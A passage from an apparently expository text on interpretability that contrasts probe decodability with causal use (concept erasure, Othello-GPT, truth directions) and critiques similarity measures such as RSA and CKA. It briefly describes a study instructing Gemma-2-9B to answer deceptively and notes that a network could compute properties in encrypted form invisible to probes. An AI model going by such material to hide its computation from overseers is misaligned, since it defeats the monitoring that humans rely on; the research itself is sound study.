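Flipping either hidden unit flips their exclusive-or, z, and also flips the output, so the network depends on z. Yet if all four inputs are equally common, a logistic regression probe on h₁ and h₂ gives every input a probability of 0.5 and scores 50%. This is because the average activation vector is (0.5, 0.5) whether z is 0 or 1, and logistic regression can't beat a constant guess when the two averages are the same. Some lines classify three of the four inputs correctly, but no line classifies all four. A small MLP probe would decode z perfectly, and so would a linear probe on the two ReLU units.

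Whether the network uses z at the first layer depends partly on what "uses" means. If we say a network uses a variable whenever changing it inside the network changes the output in the way the variable predicts, then this network uses z at both layers. One could object that the network uses only h₁ and h₂ at the first layer, and that z doesn't exist until the next one.

### Removing what a probe has found

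Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) gave early evidence that real networks resemble the first toy in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, they kept only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on equally many ordinary sentences.

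Most of this information came from word vectors learned in an earlier training run. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In a simpler experiment, networks had to compare the first letters of two strings while the letter "c" appeared at random elsewhere. Probes could also detect the "c", though less well in smaller networks.

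These experiments show that networks keep information they don't need for their task. To find out what a network does need, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed decoded information and measured the damage. Their method starts with a linear probe with weights w and subtracts from each activation vector h the part that lies along w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

In the introductory example, the probe's weights were (1, −1) and a true statement gave the activations (5, 4). Since h·w = 1 and ‖w‖² = 2, the new vector is (5, 4) − ½(1, −1) = (4.5, 4.5). The false statement's activations, (4, 5), also become (4.5, 4.5), so no probe can distinguish the two statements.

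In a larger network, a second probe can often decode the same property from another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe after each removal and repeated this until linear probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. Removing a property from activations this way is called concept erasure. They also removed the same number of random directions for comparison, because removing any direction may do some harm.

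They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Words predicted after removal | Words predicted after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
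| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Part of speech clearly matters to BERT's predictions. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did not make the predictions worse. The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks, because erasing them meant removing 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions did almost as much damage.

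The result for phrase boundaries also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in this version. When the researchers hid the word, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. This small effect suggests that BERT makes some use of phrase boundaries when it has to work the word out from context.

Elazar and colleagues assumed that a network cannot use a property if a probe for it does no better than chance. The second toy network is a counterexample when the probe is linear. The erasure procedure would remove nothing from h₁ and h₂, although the output depends entirely on their exclusive-or.

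### Matching brackets

In BERT, nobody knows in advance which properties the right answer requires. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) chose a task where this is known. They trained small transformers on sequences of balanced brackets such as ([{}]). A closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open, so "}" is the only closing bracket that can follow "([{". The basic networks had two layers with one attention head each, and handled 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They chose the right closing bracket at least 98.2% of the time when the opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

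The researchers trained probes on the residual stream to decode depth (the number of brackets currently open) and the distance between two brackets in the nested structure. They also found that, at a closing bracket, the head in the second layer gave about 98% or more of its attention to the matching opening bracket.

They then blocked this connection by setting its attention weight to zero. In networks trained on more bracket types or deeper nesting, accuracy on the distant pairs fell by 0.967, from almost 1 to almost 0. Blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014. Removing the decoded depth from the residual stream had almost no effect, although the depth probe explained 71% to 89% of the variation in depth in these networks.

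The evidence about distance is less convincing. In the basic network, the probe's predictions correlated with the true distances at only 0.35, and their average error was larger than that from always guessing the mean. We can't learn much about whether the network uses distance from a direction that captures it so poorly. The comparison with random directions is more informative. Removing eight of the 64 dimensions reduced accuracy by 0.015 when the researchers chose them with the distance probe and by 0.485 when they chose them at random, so the output step makes little use of the part of the activation space that the probe found.

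Sharma and colleagues report a result that makes the contrast less sharp. When they removed the probe's directions from the head's query and key vectors, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The decoded directions therefore probably help the head find the right bracket. Removing the same directions from the residual stream after the last block, where the probes read it, seemed harmless, perhaps because the head has already operated by that point. However, they report no random comparison for the query and key test, so part of the drop may come from removing so many dimensions at once.

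The accuracy measure also ignores some predictions for which depth would be useful. At the maximum depth, the next bracket has to be a closing one, and at depth zero, the sequence may end. If a network used depth only for these two predictions, removing the depth information would not affect which type of closing bracket it chose.

### Counting objects

In the bracket networks, information was decodable but seemed unused. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both this mismatch and its reverse in a 12-layer vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into tiles, treats each tile as a token, and computes its answer from an extra token called CLS (for "classification"). Huang and Chang trained the network to count between one and ten black shapes on a blank background, and it reached 100% accuracy.

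One test used an image with objects A and B and a copy without B. The network counted two objects in the first and one in the second. Copying the activation at object A from the first run into the second, in the middle layers, changed the answer from one to two. Copying in the other direction changed it from two to one. Both images contain A in the same place, so the token for A must have carried some information about the rest of the image.

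Linear probes recovered the count poorly from object tokens in these middle layers. In the final layers they recovered it with over 90% accuracy, but copying an object token there no longer changed the answer. Probes recovered the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still moving information from the object tokens to the CLS token in the middle layers, and that by the end, the CLS token has the information needed for the answer and the count in the object tokens goes unused. The last part follows almost directly from the design, because the answer comes from the CLS token, which the object tokens cannot affect after the last attention step.

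The reverse mismatch, where a token has an effect but a probe recovers little from it, is harder to interpret. Activation patching transfers everything in a token's vector, while the probe can detect only a total count encoded linearly. The count could be encoded nonlinearly, as in the second toy network, or the token could carry a partial signal that later layers combine with others. Tests with more objects favour a partial signal. In an image with three objects, restoring the one shared object's activation raised the answer from one to two but never to three. The probes were also trained on only about 750 images, with vectors of 768 numbers, so a lack of data may explain some of their failure in the middle layers.

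### A truth probe taken apart

Both of these networks had narrow, artificial tasks. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B, a general language model from Google. They instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, and used a probe at layer 20 to separate true statements from false ones. Given a random true statement and a random false one, the probe scored the true one higher 98% of the time.

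The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the gap between the "True" and "False" logits was to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

Removing 16 features that were on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the flips did not come from a general breakdown.

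A further comparison, always with 16 features, shows that moving the probe and moving the model are different things:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's own reading |
|---|---|---|
| Those contributing most to the probe's score on real inputs | 17.6% | 40% |
| Those on both lists | 12.1% | 5% |
| Those best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Those to which the logit gap was most sensitive | 5.4% | 6% |
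| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The set in the first row did best because the researchers also considered how active each feature was. A feature can point in the probe's direction and still contribute nothing if it is rarely active. The probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to what the model uses, just as they are to which units carry a signal.

Tiwari and colleagues found that Gemma depends on something along the probe's direction, although the paper's title suggests that the model ignores the probe. When they removed the entire direction, 18.1% of answers flipped.

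It is less certain that the features represent truth. Removing them flipped 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so there were more of those answers to flip, but they also flipped at a higher rate, about 12% compared with about 4% for "False" answers. If the features carried only the truth of the statement, removing them should make the answers depend less on whether the statement is true. A general shift towards "False" could also come from removing features that make the model more inclined to say "True" to anything.

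### A board inside a language model

In other networks, decoded directions control the output in ways that are hard to explain unless the network uses the decoded information. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the board or the rules. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps a line of one or more of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so predicting legal moves requires something close to knowledge of the whole board. The network's predictions are legal more than 99% of the time.

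In the original study, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), nonlinear probes could decode the contents of each square. Since a nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself, the researchers also tested whether the network used this information. They adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a board with one square changed. The network's next prediction then fitted the rules for the edited board, even though the list of moves had not changed.

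Linear probes at first labelled squares as black, white or empty with only 76–79% accuracy. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) found that the choice of labels was the cause. The network represents a disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. Black discs are "mine" when it is Black's turn and "theirs" when it is White's, so colour is the exclusive-or of ownership and whose turn it is. As in the second toy network, a linear probe for colour can fail even if ownership and turn are both easy to decode.

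With the right labels, linear probes reached 99% accuracy. Part of this could come from storing which player moved on each square. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the linear probe with a baseline that assumes discs never change colour. The probe closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and perfect accuracy, so the network must also track the discs that change.

The new probes made the intervention simpler as well. Nanda and colleagues changed a square by adding one vector to the residual stream at each layer:

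x′ = x + αp

where p is the direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" on that square, and α sets the strength. The network again predicted moves that suited the edited board.

Later checks supported the main finding but narrowed it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that such edits work mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. They have little effect in the last few layers, even though the probe is close to its best accuracy there, and the network may have already chosen its move by that point. The paper suggests that late in the game, when few possible moves are left, the network may rely on simpler statistical cues. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven other language models on the game and recovered the board from all of them with up to 99% accuracy. Their evidence comes from decoding, so it shows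 that such representations are common but not that all seven models use them.

### Directions for truth

Marks and Tegmark (*The Geometry of Truth*, 2023) looked for a similar effect in large language models. They compared the activations for simple true and false statements, such as statements about cities, and found that a single direction separated the two. Shifting the activations along this direction made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The difference between the mean activations for true and false statements worked better for this than the weights of an ordinary probe, as the distinction between patterns and extraction filters would suggest.

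Later work suggests there may be several truth directions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that prompt wording affects how well a direction transfers between topics. A probe trained on one set of arithmetic statements transferred poorly to factual statements when the prompt contained only the statements. When the prompt also included instructions to judge whether the statements were correct, the probe scored 0.96 on the factual ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On harder tasks, the directions failed to transfer even with instructions.

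*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) divides truth directions into general ones and ones specific to a topic. Most of the specific directions affected the model's answers, and their effect was much larger than that of the general ones. The average effect was small, though, and largest where the model was already confident. Intervening on these directions strengthened knowledge the model had but did not correct its mistakes. A general direction may therefore be good enough for detecting truth but work poorly for changing the model's answers.

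### What separates the used from the unused

The most obvious difference is whether the task requires the information. Othello-GPT can't find the legal moves without representing something like a board, whereas a network that matches brackets can find the right bracket without counting how many are open. This distinction helps most with small networks trained on one task, because a language model makes so many kinds of predictions that almost any property might help with some of them.

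The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. Editing the board works in Othello-GPT's middle layers but fails near the end, and the counting network stops responding to changes in its object tokens at about the point where probes on those tokens are most accurate. Information accumulates through the layers, so the layer with the highest probe accuracy may come after the computation that needed the information. A researcher who intervenes only at that layer could easily miss an effect.

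Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of direction also matters. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, they studied relations such as Paris being part of France. They extracted a direction for each larger category and used it both to decode the category and to change it. To move Paris to Germany, for example, they subtracted the direction for "part of France" from the activations at "Paris" and added the one for "part of Germany". They counted the change as successful if the model then rated Germany as more probable than France.

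Decoding accuracy and intervention success often differed. For categories of people, such as athletes and scientists, decoding was 92% accurate in Llama 3.2 3B, and interventions succeeded 69% of the time. In Qwen3 14B, the scores were 85% and 25% for people, and 80% and 12% for plants and animals. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions learned from one subject area often still worked for decoding in another, but interventions with them were much less successful. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the features that affect predictions are largely specific to each area. A probe can succeed by using any signal correlated with the category, including general signals that the model doesn't use to name it.

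Information can also be spread across too many directions for any one of them to matter much. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a small network that solves Sudoku puzzles by repeatedly revising an internal state. Linear probes could decode facts such as whether a row broke the rules with about 90% accuracy. Removing the probes' directions harmed performance no more than removing random ones, but removing the state itself at every step lowered the share of correctly filled cells by 19.3 percentage points. The network depends on the state, and probably on some of the decoded facts in it, but no small set of directions seems essential.

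*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case in models that handle both text and images. The researchers removed the direction that separates text from images in one such model, Chameleon-7B, while it worked on text alone. Its accuracy fell by 27.6 points at following written directions around a grid but rose by 5.6 points on logic problems. In two other models, they compared the pathway for producing images with the one for understanding them. Both pathways contained spatial information, but only the image-producing pathway had it concentrated in one direction whose removal selectively harmed spatial reasoning. The researchers see this difference as one reason why decoding and intervention can disagree.

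The two groups of results differ partly because they come from different tests. In the Othello experiments and the work on truth directions, researchers pushed the activations towards a new value, and the output changed to match. In the bracket and Sudoku experiments, they removed directions and saw little change. A push shows that later layers respond to a direction, while removal shows whether the network needs it. If a network has a backup source of the same information, its output could change after a push but not after removal. The results for part of speech in BERT and for Gemma's truth probe are especially useful because removal did change the output.

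### When removal changes nothing

A failed push or a harmless removal is tempting to read as proof that the network doesn't use the information. Barez and colleagues warn against this because the network may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another route. Sharma and colleagues came across an example when they trained four small transformers to match verbs to their subjects in artificial sentences. In three of the networks, blocking the second layer's connection from subject to verb reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth coped until they blocked the corresponding connection in the first layer as well. Testing the second layer alone would have given the wrong impression of that network. (Self-repair, as in the circuit for choosing between two names, makes harmless removals still harder to interpret.)

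A network may also rebuild information after it is erased. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers while leaving the words visible, probes on later layers could still decode it, with accuracy only about 6 to 13 points lower than usual. Later layers presumably recovered it from nonlinear traces or from other tokens. So even if BERT's predictions had survived this erasure, that would not have shown that BERT had no use for part of speech.

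The measure of behaviour can also hide an effect. Tiwari and colleagues counted flipped answers and found none in two of their twelve categories of statement. They point out that in these categories the model may have favoured its original answer too strongly for a small removal to reverse it. The logit gap is a more sensitive measure than the number of flips. If the gap falls from 6 to 3, the answer stays the same, but the odds drop from about 400 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

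A researcher who suspects that her model ignores a truth direction can make a negative result more convincing in several ways. She can use a nonlinear probe to check that the erasure removed the information, and check later layers to see whether it comes back. She can also erase the direction at several layers and tokens at once. Finally, she can run the same procedure on a property the model certainly uses, to confirm that the procedure can detect an effect.

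She can also replace the information instead of deleting it, a method that Barez and colleagues describe. She takes the part of a true statement's activation that lies along the probe's direction and substitutes it for the same part in the run for a false statement. With the weights (1, −1), removing that part from a false statement at (8, 9) gives (8.5, 8.5). Adding the true statement's part, (0.5, −0.5), gives (9, 8), the position of one of the true statements in the introductory example. If the answer changes to "True", the model uses something along that direction. If it doesn't, the model may still be using the truth of the statement in a form that her probe did not capture, because she has tested only one direction at one place in the network.

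## Do two networks with similar activity compute in the same way?

A researcher who has found a truth direction in one language model may want to know whether another model handles truth the same way. She can't compare the two unit by unit, because the seventh unit in one has no particular relation to the seventh in the other, and the layers may differ in size. Similarity measures avoid this by comparing how each network arranges the same inputs. They give a single number for a whole layer and don't require training a probe. But two networks can compute the same function even if their activity is very different, and nearly identical activity doesn't guarantee that they do.

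### Comparing arrangements of inputs

Neuroscientists faced the matching problem first, because a voxel in one person's brain has no exact counterpart in another's, let alone in a computer model. They addressed it with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which describes each system by the distances between its responses to different stimuli. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains that these distances let researchers compare brains with models, with behaviour, and across individuals and species. One influential study, described in the review *Representational maps in the brain*, applied RSA to fMRI scans of people and single-neuron recordings from monkeys.

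RSA takes three steps:

1. Give both systems the same N inputs and record the activation vectors, x₁ to x_N in system A and y₁ to y_N in system B.
2. Within each system, compute the distance between every pair of inputs, for example Aᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ and Bᵢⱼ = ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖.
3. Correlate the two lists of distances, usually by rank: RSA = ρ(A, B).

Suppose a network with two units responds to a cat with (4, 1), a dog with (4, 2) and a house with (0, 5). The distances are 1 between cat and dog, 5 between dog and house, and 5.7 between cat and house. A second network, with three units, responds to the same inputs with (0, 0, 3), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 0), so the corresponding distances are 1, 3.7 and 4.1. The RSA score is 1 because the distances have the same order in both networks. A real study needs more inputs, and 100 images give 4,950 distances.

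Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which came into use for artificial networks in 2019, starts from inner products instead of distances. The researcher subtracts each network's average activation vector, then computes Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ for every pair of inputs in one network and Lᵢⱼ = yᵢ·yⱼ in the other. The score is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs. This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when one treats each table as a long vector. It equals 1 if the tables are proportional.

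*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) points out that RSA with ordinary distances depends on the same table of inner products, because ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. Neither measure can therefore detect a change that leaves the table the same, such as rotating all the activation vectors together. Multiplying all the vectors by the same number also leaves both scores unchanged.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) summarises a dispute over which changes a similarity measure should ignore. Some researchers wanted to ignore every invertible linear map, since the next layer's weights can undo it. The researchers who introduced CKA replied that such a measure fails when there are more units than inputs. With 600 statements and 4,000 units, a linear map can almost always turn one network's activations into the other's exactly, even if the two networks have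 nothing in common. According to *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026), such a permissive measure also makes trained and untrained networks look alike.

CKA also has a problem with small samples. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that it can report spurious similarity, depending on the ratio of units to inputs. This happens because random vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly at right angles to one another, so any two random layers produce almost the same table. If both layers contained only independent random numbers, the expected score would be about D/(D + N) for D units and N inputs, or 0.87 for 4,000 units and 600 statements. A corrected version, called debiased CKA, removes most of this error. Both measures remain in use. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*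 (2026), for example, uses RSA and debiased CKA to check its comparisons between models and brains.

### One function, many representations

A more basic problem remains even with unlimited data. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed it in a network simple enough for exact proofs. The network has two layers of weights and no nonlinear functions:

h = W₁x, y = W₂h

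Here x is the input, h is the hidden layer's activation vector and y is the output. Take any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ by QW₁ and replace W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹. The new output is

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

which is the old output, for every possible input. The hidden activations, however, have changed from h to Qh.

For example, let W₁ be the identity matrix, so that h = x, and let Q = ((1, 1), (0, 1)). The hidden vectors for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) originally have a cosine of 0. Multiplying by Q turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The new second layer first multiplies by Q⁻¹ = ((1, −1), (0, 1)), which turns (1, 1) back into (0, 1), so the output stays the same.

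Adding the inputs (−1, 0) and (0, −1) gives enough pairs to compute both similarity scores. CKA between the original network and its altered copy is 0.80, but RSA is only 0.43. A researcher who saw the RSA score might well conclude that the two networks work differently, although they give the same output for every input.

Conversely, two networks with the same W₁ and different W₂ have identical hidden activity, so both scores are 1, but their outputs can be opposite.

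Braun and colleagues proved that a network can solve a task perfectly with almost any similarity table in its hidden layer. They demonstrated this with a network that learned where items belong in a hierarchy. They chose weights that arranged the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved the task.

They also let the networks' weights drift at random among settings that solve a task. A linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden-layer activity soon failed, though the network's outputs never changed. Neuroscientists have similarly found that animals' neural responses to a familiar stimulus can change over time while behaviour stays stable. Such drift need not mean that the animal has learned or forgotten anything.

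### What ties a representation to its task

Separately trained networks often have similar representations, which is puzzling if a network's function doesn't determine its representation. Braun and colleagues looked for pressures that could explain this similarity and found that two obvious candidates do not explain it.

Good generalisation doesn't distinguish the altered network from the original. Both give the same output on every input, including inputs outside the training data, so their test scores must be the same. Robustness to input noise doesn't distinguish them either. The expected error from such noise is proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², the sum of the squared entries of the product W₂W₁, plus a constant. Q cancels out of that product, so the expected error is the same for both networks.

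Noise in the weights has a different effect. With suitably scaled noise in both layers, the expected error over P training examples is

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c) / 2P

where the columns of X are the inputs and c is a constant. Large hidden activations magnify errors in W₂, and a large W₂ magnifies errors in W₁. In the worked case, with the two inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and W₂ also the identity, the two squared terms add up to 2 + 2 = 4. After the change, they add up to 3 + 3 = 6, so the altered network is more fragile. All the networks that minimise this error have the same similarity table, and the table depends only on the task's data.

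Keeping the weights as small as possible also determines the table, but this table generally differs from the one that weight noise favours. Two networks can therefore compute the same function, each with a table determined by its task, and still have an RSA below 1.

In networks with the ReLU function, Q can no longer be just any matrix, but there is still plenty of freedom. For example, one can duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add units with outgoing weights of zero. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small weights, and its similarity table reflected the ten digits. They then altered the network until its activations on 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while its answers stayed the same across the whole training set. In separate tests, networks with added or rescaled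 units lost accuracy faster than the originals under weight noise, as the linear theory suggests. (Duplicates held up better than the rest because the noise in the copies partly averages out.)

How much this freedom matters in practice depends on which solutions training usually produces. Gradient descent tends to favour some solutions over others, and Braun and colleagues consider this a plausible reason why networks converge. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes a stronger argument for comparing representations. It holds that if a task is hard enough and the networks solve it without superfluous parts, even a loose resemblance between them implies a close one. RSA and CKA can still mislead because two networks may contain different numbers of copies of the same unit, but the paper argues that researchers can correct for that. It is doubtful that large language models are free of superfluous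 parts, since circuit research has found backup components in GPT-2 small.

### How the units are organised

Rotating a network's activations doesn't change its RSA or CKA scores, but it can change what individual units respond to. Suppose a network responds to cats with (1, 0) and to dogs with (0, 1), so each unit responds to only one animal. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) for cats and (−0.71, 0.71) for dogs. The distance between the two responses is the same as before, but both units now respond to both animals.

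In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences go unnoticed in trained networks. They trained small image networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST data set and studied the 800 units just before the output. In half the networks, an extra training objective pushed units that preferred the same digit to respond alike, so the units formed groups, each responding mainly to one digit.

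To measure how the units are organised, the researchers treat each unit as a point whose position depends on its responses to all the inputs, so units that respond alike lie close together. (RSA instead treats each input as a point and the units as coordinates.) The researchers then compress the responses, link each unit to its near neighbours and use the links to lay out a cloud of points, which they call the encoding manifold. For the mouse retina, this cloud splits into clusters that match known cell types, while for mouse primary visual cortex it forms a continuum.

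They then compare two clouds using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance:

GW = √(min over π of Σ |Cᵢₖ − Dⱼₗ|² πᵢⱼ πₖₗ)

C holds the distances between units in one network, D holds those in the other, and π describes how much each unit in the first is matched to each unit in the second. The sum is small if units that are close together in one network match units that are close together in the other. The researchers convert this distance to a score that is 1 for clouds of the same shape and 0 for clouds that match as poorly as a cloud and a single point.

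The results below are averages over 20 networks of each kind, with the similarity scores measured relative to ordinary training.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Training with grouped units |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Similarity of unit organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on clear images | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred images | 31.8% | 28.2% |

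CKA and RSA did not detect the reorganisation. The networks also differed in which units their answers depended on, which would matter to a circuit analyst. In the grouped networks, the units that mattered for one digit overlapped less with those that mattered for another (0.407 compared with 0.463, where 1 is complete overlap).

The evidence that the two kinds of network behave differently is weaker. The difference on blurred images is statistically significant only when the researchers pool the strongest levels of blur. The extra objective also made units more selective and changed their connections, so one can't attribute the difference in behaviour to grouping alone. When Bertram and colleagues made the objective five times stronger, CKA fell to 0.94 and RSA to 0.90, so large enough changes in unit organisation do affect these measures.

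Bertram and colleagues also selected small groups of neurons from recordings of mouse retina and visual cortex. With a good selection method, 5% of the neurons or fewer were enough to score close to the maximum on most measures of similarity to the full population. A model of the visual cortex could therefore score well by matching only a small part of what the neurons there do.

### Strong and weak features

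Rotations and matrices like Q change the representation of every property at once. Training can also make a network represent one property much more strongly than another, even if it computes both perfectly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. It had to report an easy feature, the value of one particular input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. It learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

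The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. They predicted the activation vector φ from the feature's value alone and computed

R² = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (total variance of φ)

The easy feature explained more than half of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, but the network used both. Pushing the activations along the easy feature's direction flipped the easy answer without changing the hard one, and pushing along the hard feature's direction did the reverse. The hard answer took a smaller push to flip because its two values lie closer together.

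The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and it narrowed when the researchers trained the hard feature before the easy one. It also arises partly because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways. For example, it can compute the exclusive-or of two inputs as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Each method creates different intermediate signals, which spread the variance over more directions.

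This imbalance makes principal component analysis (PCA), a common way of simplifying activations, misleading. PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. A plot of the first two components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. The network needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard feature.

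A simplified calculation shows what happens to CKA. Suppose the easy and hard features are independent, each takes the values +1 and −1 equally often, and each has its own direction. Network A represents the easy feature with a variance of 10 and the hard one with a variance of 1. Comparing it with three other networks gives:

| Network | Variance of easy feature | Variance of hard feature | CKA with network A |
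|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.995 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 0.20 |

Network D computes the same two features as A but scores only 0.20, while network B scores 0.995 even though it can't do the hard task.

Trained networks showed the same pattern under representational similarity analysis (RSA). In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy tasks.

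The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. In one experiment, image networks whose layers add to a residual stream, as in a transformer, represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. Some combinations of training settings also gave small networks a slight bias towards hard features.

If brains have similar biases, the consequences for neuroscience could be serious. Quite different artificial networks often predict brain activity about equally well. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this may be because the simplest features dominate every network's activity, whatever else it computes. A more optimistic explanation is that learning systems arrive at similar solutions because they face shared constraints. We can't tell from the similarity scores alone which explanation is right.

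### Computing on encrypted data

In all these examples, a suitable decoder could still find the features. Lampinen and colleagues show that even this is not guaranteed, using the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

A simple scheme that works for addition hides each number by adding a secret key and keeping only the last two digits. With the keys 58 and 71, the number 3 becomes 61, and 4 becomes 75. Adding the encrypted numbers gives 136, which becomes 36. Someone who knows the keys subtracts their sum, 129, to get −93, then adds 100 to get 7. Whoever added the encrypted numbers never saw the 3, the 4 or the 7. If every number gets a new random key, the encrypted values reveal nothing to anyone without the keys. Fully homomorphic schemes are much more complicated, but they allow any calculation made up of additions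 and multiplications.

A network that worked this way could compute a property at every step while a linear probe scored no better than chance and RSA showed no sign that the network treated similar inputs alike. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this kind of computational demand may help push real networks towards simpler formats. The example therefore doesn't make encrypted representations likely in a language model, but it rules out any general argument that a network must represent what it computes in a readable form.

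### What a simple decoder could extract

The best defence of similarity measures is that they compare only what a simple decoder could extract from two layers. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had already linked CKA to linear decoding, and that nobody designed these measures to show that two networks contain the same circuits.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, develop this defence. Unlike mutual information, usable information counts only what a chosen family of decoders, V, can extract:

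I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

Z is the activations and Y is the property to predict. H_V(Y) is the lowest average prediction error, measured in bits, that decoders in V can reach without seeing the activations, and H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest they can reach when they see the activations. Logistic regression can extract 0 bits about the answer from the two hidden units of the earlier exclusive-or network, while an unrestricted decoder can extract 1 bit.

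In Almudévar and Ortega's measure, whether two layers count as the same depends on which transformations the decoder may use. They measure how well an allowed transformation can reconstruct each layer from the other, and the score is the share of variance recovered in the worse direction. In the linear network above, Q turns the original activations into the altered ones exactly, and Q⁻¹ turns them back. The score is therefore 1 if all linear transformations are allowed, but 0.83 if only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling are allowed.

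The researchers trained or collected 58 image networks and made 12,459 comparisons between layers. For the simpler, fully connected networks, they compared the standard measures with a score for how well a rotation and a uniform change of scale could turn one layer into the other. This score accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA and 91% of the variation in RSA, so both measures are good estimates of it.

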